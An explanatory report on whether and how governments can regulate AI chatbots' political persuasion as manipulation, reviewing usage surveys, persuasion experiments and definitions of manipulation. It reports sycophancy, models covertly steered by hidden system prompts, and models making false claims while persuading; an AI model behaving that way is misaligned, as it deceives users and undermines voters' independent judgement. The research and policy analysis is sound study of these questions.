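# Regulating AI Political Persuasion as Manipulation Without Suppressing Views Governments Dislike

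## What governments want to regulate, and why it is disputed

AI chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, that answer users' questions. Many of these questions are political, such as what a candidate stands for, whether a minister's claim is true, or whether a new tax would work. The answers can change people's opinions, and governments have begun to write rules for them. The European Union bans certain manipulative techniques in AI systems. Brazil bars chatbots from giving opinions about candidates. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, has proposed treating some hidden steering of chatbots as deceiving the chatbots' customers.

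Few people defend lying to voters or playing on their fears without their knowledge. But an accurate answer can also persuade voters, and an official who dislikes its effect has a motive to call it manipulation. The difficulty is writing a rule that prohibits lies but not accurate answers, whichever party runs the agency that applies it.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to the Pew Research Center survey *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, 15% of adults told Pew that they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% said they never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

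Even fewer people use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that three weeks before the November 2026 midterms, 8% of U.S. adults, or some 20 million people, said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of these users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to a local news account of the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). So perhaps 3% of American adults asked a chatbot for help deciding how to vote. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 63% said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help pick a candidate.

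Figures abroad are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the countries it covers use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and 1% call AI their main news source.

These figures leave out people who read AI text without ever opening a chatbot. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes. A rule that covers only chatbots would miss much of the political text that AI systems write.

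### How a chatbot comes to give a political answer

Chatbots run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. A model gets its knowledge, and probably some of its political leanings, from these documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three models whose data is public. Only about 5% of the documents from the first stage of training leaned politically, but among those there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the average correlation between the lean of the text and the lean of the models' answers was 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). Eight issues is a small sample, and the researchers note that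 a correlation does not show that the text caused the answers.

Governments also influence the text that models are trained on. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. It also found that models became more favourable to the Chinese government after further training on media that the Chinese state coordinates. The mix of training text can change without anyone at an AI company choosing to change it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that, among English-language state media pages in a large web collection, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It attributes the last jump to publishers, mainly independent ones, blocking the programs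 that collect web pages. State media, whether editorially controlled or independent, made up only about 0.2% of the English pages by then, but nearly 18% of those in Uyghur.

A model fresh from this training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Timoneda (2026), *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with a question about Germany. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first show it requests paired with good replies. Then the model writes several answers to one request, human raters rank them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind of answer raters prefer. Somebody has to tell the raters what a good political answer is, including when the model should answer or decline and which questions have a right answer. OpenAI calls its published rules a Model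 Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Raters also tend to like agreement, so models learn to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

A company can change the behaviour of a model already in service without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that users usually do not see. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model was given the same questions under two system prompts, with nothing else changed. The model agreed with the user when the prompt made support for the user's stated view the top priority, and corrected the user when the prompt made factual accuracy the top priority. A company can also add filters that block a request or alter an answer before the user sees it.

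Many chatbots search the web before they answer and base their answers on the pages they find. Li and colleagues tested how this affects answers about territorial disputes. When they gave a model articles from one country's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claims. The shift was strongest when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners.

The last factor is what the user writes. A model asked for a one-sided essay will produce one. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini gave far more polarised text when users asked it to write something for them than when they asked for information or its opinion. Responses can also depend on what users reveal about themselves. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which the users differed only in the political views they revealed in small talk. On abortion, OpenAI's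 GPT moved toward each user's view, while Google's Gemma took no position for anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position regardless of the user's views.

A developer can steer the model at nearly all of these points. It can choose the training text, though that is slow and imprecise. It can also write the rules for post-training, rewrite the system prompt, and decide which websites a search may return. It cannot choose the user's words, but it can decide how much the model adapts its answers to them. Timoneda points out that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer. A regulator that wants to prove deliberate steering will therefore need documents or witnesses from inside the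 company.

### Six terms

In ordinary speech, the terms in this dispute overlap in meaning. The table defines each one, with examples from an imaginary city about to vote on a rent cap.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An answer that sets out what the evidence supports and how strongly, even when it reaches a political conclusion | Asked whether the cap would slow building, a chatbot answers that it probably would, and gives the studies and their weak points |
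| Persuasion | Any attempt to change what someone believes or does, by fair means or unfair | A tenants' group publishes its reasons for a yes vote |
| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief, by a false statement, a misleading true one or an omission | A chatbot lists two cities where a cap worked and leaves out six where it failed |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by getting around a person's reasoning or awareness; scholars and lawmakers dispute the exact definition | A chatbot picks up that a user dreads eviction and works that dread into every answer about the cap |
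| Slant | A systematic lean toward one political side in a model's answers, as measured by a stated method | Graders score 500 answers on housing and find that most favour the tenants' side |
| Steering | A developer's deliberate shaping of a model's answers toward a chosen objective, through training or instructions | A company's system prompt tells the chatbot to speak well of the cap |

Much confusion comes from treating one of these as proof of another. Slant does not prove steering, since the models that Ceron and colleagues studied mostly leaned the same way before and after post-training. Steering can also be unobjectionable, as with an instruction to put accuracy first. An accurate assessment may well change someone's vote without being intended to. Slant is the awkward case, because a model that faithfully reports evidence favouring one party will appear slanted under any method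 that defines neutral answers as those in the middle.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

In the simplest case, a person uses AI to persuade other people. For example, a campaign worker has a chatbot write forty letters to the editor in favour of the rent cap. The campaign is the speaker, and it uses the model much as it would use a word processor. If the letters contain lies, there is already someone who can be held legally responsible.

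A company that steers its own model politically is a different case, because users have not asked to be influenced and may not know it is happening. Some companies are open about their aims. xAI's leadership presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too "woke", and Timoneda cites analyses that found Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right by 2025. A user who chose Grok for its politics has hardly been tricked. The harder case is a company that advertises neutrality but privately instructs its model to favour a side.

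Chatbots also answer questions without anyone intending to persuade the user, though the answers may still be wrong or slanted. Most people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information seem to have wanted this kind of answer, such as a candidate's position or a check on a rumour.

People often use evidence about one of these situations in arguments about another. An experiment in which researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a candidate measures what a campaign or a company could do with the chatbot, not what happens when a voter asks about the candidate's tax plan and gets a straight answer. A law based on such an experiment should not cover straight answers without further evidence.

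### The case for regulation

Supporters of regulation first point to the scale of AI use. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That is a larger audience than any newspaper has had, and a single change to a system prompt can reach every user of a product at once.

The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, so they are relying on chatbots to assess the same outlets that might correct the chatbots' errors. But Haner reported that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. In the week of the midterms, McQue (2026) also reported, in *AI chatbots are becoming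 political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

The argument from invisibility seems stronger than either. Anyone can buy a partisan newspaper and see what its other readers see, but a chatbot writes each answer privately for one person. The user whom Claude declined to answer on abortion could not know that a more conservative user got a reply. Timoneda observes that such differences exist only between conversations. A single user therefore cannot detect them, and the company can change the policy behind them without notice.

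Finally, a few private firms hold this power, and voters cannot remove the people who write their rules for post-training. Gottfried and colleagues report that ChatGPT reaches 44% of US adults and Gemini about a quarter, while Grok and Claude each reach a tenth or fewer.

### The case against it

Opponents mostly accept these facts but object to the remedy. Under a government rule, an official would decide whether a given answer was manipulation or assessment. Suppose a user asks whether the governing party kept its promise on housing, and the chatbot correctly answers that it did not. If the party complains, the director of the agency that handles the complaint may be someone the party appointed. Even an honest director would be ruling on a question in which the government has a stake.

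China's rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity, as Timoneda notes. Democracies' rules against manipulation are narrower, but they can also leave an official to judge whether a political answer is acceptable.

Americans seem to judge a regulator partly by who controls it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats. About six in ten adults also lack confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

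If a law requires neutrality, someone must still decide what counts as neutral. Timoneda had to choose targets before his experiment. He chose the middle of a ten-point scale for abortion, and the top for the view that humans cause climate change and that it is serious. Those choices are defensible, and other researchers are free to make different ones, but under a binding rule an official would choose, and a company that disagreed would pay a fine. Ceron and colleagues doubt that real neutrality is possible, since giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism.

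When companies under threat of punishment cannot predict how an official will interpret an AI's answer, it is also safer for them to have the AI refuse, which leaves a user who wanted to check a rumour without an answer.

The two sides are less opposed than they sound. The best argument for regulation is about what companies conceal, while the best argument against it is about officials judging what an AI says. Whether a rule can address concealment without having officials judge the AI's answers depends on the rule's details and, to some extent, on three ideas from free-speech law.

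### Content, viewpoint and commerce

A content-based rule applies to speech based on its subject or message. For example, a law might bar chatbots from discussing candidates in the month before an election. This law favours no side, but an official has to read a chatbot's answer to know whether the company broke it. American courts are suspicious of content-based rules and usually require the government to show that it has a very strong reason for the rule and that the rule is narrow.

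Viewpoint discrimination is worse treatment of speech because of the opinion it expresses. A rule that let chatbots praise a rent cap but forbade them to criticise it would be a clear example, and US courts almost never allow such a rule. A less obvious danger is that an agency can take a rule that mentions no opinion and enforce it only against answers that hurt the agency's allies.

Commercial speech is speech that mainly proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, and US law protects it less than political speech. The government can punish a false claim about a product much more easily than a false claim about a tax. Regulators may therefore prefer to regulate what a company tells customers about its chatbot, for instance that it is "unbiased", and leave the chatbot's answers alone. The risk is that they could come to treat the answers as commercial speech too. An answer about taxes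 does not become advertising because the user pays a monthly fee, any more than an editorial does because someone bought the newspaper.

### The parts of a rule

Any rule on this subject has the same parts, and political preference can influence each one. A simple example is a rule that bars companies from secretly steering their chatbots toward a candidate.

The *conduct covered* is secret steering by a company. It does not include campaign workers using the chatbot to write letters, or an honest answer that happens to flatter one candidate. The *test* separates a violation from lawful behaviour, here by whether the company meant to favour the candidate and whether it hid the fact. Officials applying this test judge the company's acts. If they had to decide whether answers were "unfair" to a candidate, they would be judging the answers' conclusions and would have far more discretion.

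*Measurement* means checking how a chatbot handles political requests. Regulators might demand the system prompt or test the chatbot from outside with paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in political side. Anthropic tests its own models with paired prompts. Outside tests can mislead, especially when their results are averaged. Timoneda shows that a model that refuses every question about abortion, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear could all average exactly 5 on a ten-point scale.

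The *enforcer* may be a consumer agency, an election court, a state prosecutor or a private person who sues, and some of these answer to politicians much more closely than others. The *penalty* may be a fine, an order to change the product or a ban. It also affects the *company response*, since a heavy fine and a vague test give a firm strong reason to have its chatbot decline all political questions, including those the rule was not meant to cover. In *court review*, judges decide whether the rule survives and how far to second-guess the enforcer. Review often comes late, and a company that has already changed its chatbot to avoid trouble may never bring a case.

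## How chatbots change political opinions

A rule against political manipulation by chatbots assumes that they can change political opinions, and whoever writes it needs to know how. Researchers have tested whether and how chatbots do this on tens of thousands of people, mostly with one basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100, then chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive chat. The effect of the conversation is the difference, in points, between the two groups' final ratings.

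### How large the effects are and how long they last

The largest of these projects is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 models argue positions on 707 political issues with British adults, in more than 91,000 conversations. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points toward the model's side, or by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with it at the start. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a chat with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, remained.

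*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion project published in *Nature* at the same time, covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. It randomly assigned voters to chat with a model that argued for one of two candidates, or about a ballot measure. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chats moved voters in all three countries toward the candidate they liked less. Before the 2024 US election, this happened with both Trump's and Harris's voters.

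In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. Later work found AI more persuasive than people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

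The same researchers went back to their participants five to ten months later, the longest follow-up of this kind so far. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. So a chat in the spring probably has little effect on an autumn election, though one in the last week might have much more.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with political advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A short campaign video raised the share in favour by about 13.5 percentage points, and a chat raised it by about 20. The comparison slightly favours the chat, because the video lasted a minute at most,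 while the model wrote some 600 words in a typical chat.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which models urged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions by giving a name and email address. In the second experiment, the chats raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

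### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. They also used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
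|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | Fell to 62% in the newer GPT-4o, from 78% under other instructions |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points | Rose with size when post-training was the same |
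| Adapting arguments to the user | 0.4 points | – |
| Training on earlier persuasive chats (open models) | 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero | Rose by 4.9 percentage points |

Post-training made the largest difference. For the method in the second row, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change it most. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop persuaded people at least as well as the older version of GPT-4o. A rule that covers only the largest companies would therefore leave out some very persuasive chatbots.

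The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, while plain instructions to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3. Two methods psychologists developed for human persuaders did worse than the plain instructions: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on exchanging personal stories without judgement.

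Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given how much the public has worried about it. The models received users' stated reasons for their views, and in some versions their age, gender and party, but the gain never exceeded one point. Similarly, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

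The successful methods all put more factual claims into a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. This is only a correlation, but the debater study came closer to testing whether more claims cause more persuasion. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared.

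Chen and colleagues, however, used the same fact-heavy instructions and found no benefit on average. The instructions made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 less so, reducing its effect from about 17 percentage points to 13. Current chatbots probably persuade mainly through facts, but how well this works depends on the model.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the table, the changes that added most to persuasion, apart from size, also made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the *Science* experiments were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

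The false claims do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". More likely, a model pushed to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and continues with false claims.

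Users are poor at noticing false claims. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the other person felt lied to. False claims were also as closely associated with people feeling that they had learned a lot as true claims were.

Chatbots may make more errors when arguing for one political side than for the other. Lin and colleagues found more inaccuracies from models that supported right-wing candidates, according to a summary of their *Nature* experiments by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", and that the uneven errors appeared even though the models were instructed to be truthful. These models were arguing for a candidate, so the gap may not exist when chatbots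 answer voters' questions without trying to persuade them.

### Rules about tricks and rules about accuracy

In these experiments, much of the chatbots' influence came from conversations that resembled an argument with a well-read opponent. A rule against psychological tricks, such as playing on fear or exploiting what a company knows about a user, would not cover this influence, though legislators who want to stop manipulation are likely to think of such tricks first. Where the chatbot's claims are true, leaving this influence alone may be the right result, because people are supposed to change their minds when they learn something.

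Whether using many claims to persuade someone counts as manipulation depends partly on why it works, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Each claim might add a reason, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. But people may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, which is closer to bypassing their reasoning.

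A rule against tricks may matter more when a chatbot is trying to get people to act than when it is trying to change their opinions. In the petition experiments, the fact-heavy approach was the least effective of the eight that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The most effective approach raised it by 23.7 points and let the model combine facts with methods such as stirring emotion, asking for small commitments first and warning of later regret. But many of these methods are standard in human fundraising, so a legislator would have to explain why a charity's chatbot may not use them when its volunteers may.

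The alternative is to regulate accuracy. This would protect people from false beliefs, which is worthwhile in itself, but it might not make chatbots much less persuasive. If false claims don't add to a chatbot's persuasiveness, a company could remove them and keep most of its influence.

An accuracy rule could also affect parties unequally without mentioning any of them. Suppose an agency fines a company for each false claim its chatbot makes about an election. If models make more errors when they argue for right-wing candidates, most of the fines will be for arguments supporting the right. The company could reduce its fines by making the chatbot refuse to argue for those candidates, which would leave conservative campaign workers with less help than liberal ones. Punishing a claim for being false is not viewpoint discrimination, but an agency run by the right's opponents could exploit the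 difference in error rates by choosing which conversations to check, and an agency run by the right could dismiss the fact-checkers as biased and appoint its own.

In a press release that The Good Men Project reprinted, Rand warned that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, a chatbot could make only true claims about rent caps but leave out the cities where one failed. A rule could require answers to be complete as well as accurate, but an official would then have to decide which facts a political answer should include. That decision leaves far more room for political preference than checking a date or a statistic does.

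### Warnings, and what voters think of AI campaigns

Warning users about AI persuasion can reduce its effect, and it does not require anyone to judge individual answers. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some participants saw a short text before chatting with a model set up to change their views. The text explained that developers or others can prompt models to persuade, and that a model may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and 15 other political questions, the warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection. Participants' trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

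This result is encouraging for a cheap measure, though in absolute terms the warning prevented a shift of only about two points. Participants also read it immediately before the chat, whereas users who see a notice every day may soon ignore it, as they do cookie banners.

Every model in the experiment was being used to persuade, so the warning was always warranted. A label on all political answers would also cover honest assessments, and people might discount those too, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) suggests. In that study, ChatGPT corrected people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, and was instructed not to fabricate evidence or deceive. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A politician who dislikes an accurate answer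 can therefore make it less persuasive by calling the chatbot partisan, and an official warning about one company's chatbot could do the same with more authority.

Voters dislike campaigns that use AI to talk to them, whether or not it changes their minds. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign contact on an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether a human or a chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable than the human and more threatening to their freedom to form opinions, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. People had similar objections to openly persuasive contact, even when a human made it.

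Campaigns therefore have some reason to hold back even without a law, provided voters can tell that they are talking to a machine. This supports disclosure more than it supports a ban, since people in the study also objected to human campaigners who openly tried to persuade them, and nobody proposes to outlaw canvassing.

### Chatbots in ordinary use

Experiments like these are good at showing the effect of a conversation once it takes place. Researchers randomly choose who gets the persuasive chat, so any difference between the groups is very likely due to it. Comparisons between models or instructions should also carry over reasonably well to other settings, even if the exact effect sizes do not. But the researchers pay people to discuss a subject they might never have raised, with no rival campaign interrupting, and measure most of the effects minutes later. In the *Nature* experiments,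 participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The experiments don't show how often people have such conversations in ordinary life, or how the conversations affect an election in which both sides are campaigning.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a working chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who were paid to use it regularly but could talk about whatever they liked. After four weeks of ordinary use, they changed the system prompt for one group to tell the model to argue against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

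Over eight weeks, the hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single, openly persuasive chat at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, the open chat would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

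The model had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. The message also had little effect on the people it reached. Among users who had at least one persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. One likely reason is that a few sentences in a chat about something else are much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users who got the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

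These results give less reason to fear that chatbots will change people's political opinions during unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday. They are less reassuring about people who bring up politics themselves. In an earlier part of the same study, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly told to take a favourable view with some users and a balanced one with the rest. These users were in much the same position as a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate's tax plan. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

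Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01%. A small share of conversations can still involve millions of people.

The study also suggests that a rule requiring proof that hidden steering changed opinions would be very hard to enforce. Velez and colleagues controlled the system prompt, assigned users at random and followed them for eight weeks, and they could only just detect an effect. An agency investigating a company after an election will have none of those advantages. A rule against hidden instructions to steer users would require only evidence that such an instruction existed.

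In each of these experiments, some models were instructed to take a side. There is less evidence about chatbots without such instructions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports on 83 people who discussed an issue with one of three chatbots. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot reinforced their view and 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced.

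That last figure represents only nine people, and since everyone talked to a chatbot, there was no comparison group to rule out that some of them changed their minds just by thinking about the issue for longer. But balanced answers could plausibly change opinions, because learning the arguments on each side often does. A regulator who treated every change of opinion as a sign of manipulation would have to count those nine people as manipulated.

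## Tests that separate manipulation from assessment

A change of opinion does not by itself show manipulation, so a regulator needs a test of how a chatbot's answer works or why the company made it answer that way. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with ten tactics one person might use to influence another, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and playing on fears. People would ordinarily call all ten manipulation, but philosophers have not agreed on a theory of what they have in common, and a sizeable minority doubt that a single definition is possible.

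For a legislator, the choice of definition has a practical consequence, because it determines what an official must decide before punishing a company.

### One question and five answers

Suppose a government proposes a 25% tariff on imported steel. A woman who works at a washing-machine factory has told a chatbot that she is afraid of losing her job. She asks the chatbot whether the tariff would raise household prices and whether the country should adopt it.

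In this invented country, economists have published five studies. Four estimate that the tariff would cost the average household between $40 and $120 a year, and one finds almost no effect. Steel mills would gain about 3,000 jobs, while factories that buy steel would lose between 2,000 and 20,000. Supporters also argue that the country needs its own steel in case of war. The chatbot might give any of these answers:

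- *Summary*: all five studies, both job estimates, the main uncertainties and the wartime argument, with the conclusion that prices would probably rise a little.
- *Recommendation*: the same summary, plus the advice that the country should probably reject the tariff unless it cares a great deal about having steel in wartime.
- *One-sided answer*: four studies expect household costs to rise, by as much as $120 a year, and factories could lose up to 20,000 jobs. Both statements are true, but the fifth study, the lower estimates, the new mill jobs and the wartime argument are missing.
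- *False figure*: the summary again, but with $1,200 in place of $120.
- *Fear appeal*: a reminder that she is afraid of losing her job, an invitation to imagine telling her children, and a plea to stop the tariff before it is too late. It contains no false statement.

The minister who proposed the tariff would probably dislike all five, but a good test should not let the minister's officials penalize the summary or the recommendation.

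*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four possible elements of a definition of manipulation. An AI system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. It has *intent* if its behaviour is best understood as planning toward some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and *harm* is the damage its influence does to them. Carroll and colleagues find problems with each element and do not settle on a final definition. Other proposed definitions use falsehood or damage to a person's reasoning as the test.

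### Falsehood

The simplest test is whether an answer contains a false statement. An official can compare $1,200 with the published studies, and officials from any party should reach the same result. But this test catches only the false figure. As Carroll and colleagues point out, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes.

A test of factual truth becomes easier to abuse when it covers forecasts. An official who prefers the fifth study could declare the prediction "Prices would probably rise" false. The official would have much less freedom to do this if the rule covered only claims that can be checked against a record, such as what a study found or what a bill contains. The test does not apply to the advice to reject the tariff, because that is a judgement about what the country should do.

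*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposes defining deception in terms of false impressions about the AI system itself, such as its goals, abilities or knowledge. The definition also requires intent and a likelihood of significant harm. The part about false impressions could cover the one-sided answer if the company presented its chatbot as neutral while giving it the goal of defeating the tariff. An official would then compare the company's description with the chatbot's actual goal, without needing an opinion about steel.

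### Hidden influence

The best-known definition of online manipulation is hidden influence, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). Under their definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. Persuasion and coercion are usually open, because people know that someone is giving them reasons or restricting their options. Susser and colleagues count deception as manipulation, along with presenting true information in a way that leads people to interpret it as the manipulator wants.

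The summary and the recommendation pass this test because the user can see both the conclusion and the reasons for it. The one-sided answer fails if the company selected the facts to turn her against the tariff, because she cannot see what was left out or that it was left out deliberately. The fear appeal is harder to classify because its tactic is so obvious that she may well recognise it, in which case nothing about it is hidden.

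The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks cases like this refute the definition. In one of his examples, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. She knows exactly what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues would reply that people like the father have usually tried to hide their tactics and failed.

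Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the victim notices it. A government could then reduce manipulation by teaching the public to recognise it, even if companies carried on as before. Under that definition, the warnings about AI persuasion described earlier would turn some manipulation into open influence without any change to the chatbots.

To apply this test, an official must decide what the user knew and what she could easily have found out. The official doesn't need a view about tariffs, which is a considerable advantage. But Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it is unclear which of these should count. Hardly any user knows why a chatbot chose the studies it cites, so an official who wanted to punish the summary could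 call it hidden influence too.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. Under this definition, an official who wanted to penalize the summary would need evidence that it had some purpose other than answering the question.

### Damage to reasoning

Other tests concern how an influence affects a person's reasoning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Klenk quotes, calls an action manipulative to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to someone's capacity for reflection and deliberation. To apply the word "sufficiently", an official would have to decide how much reflection a political answer should encourage.

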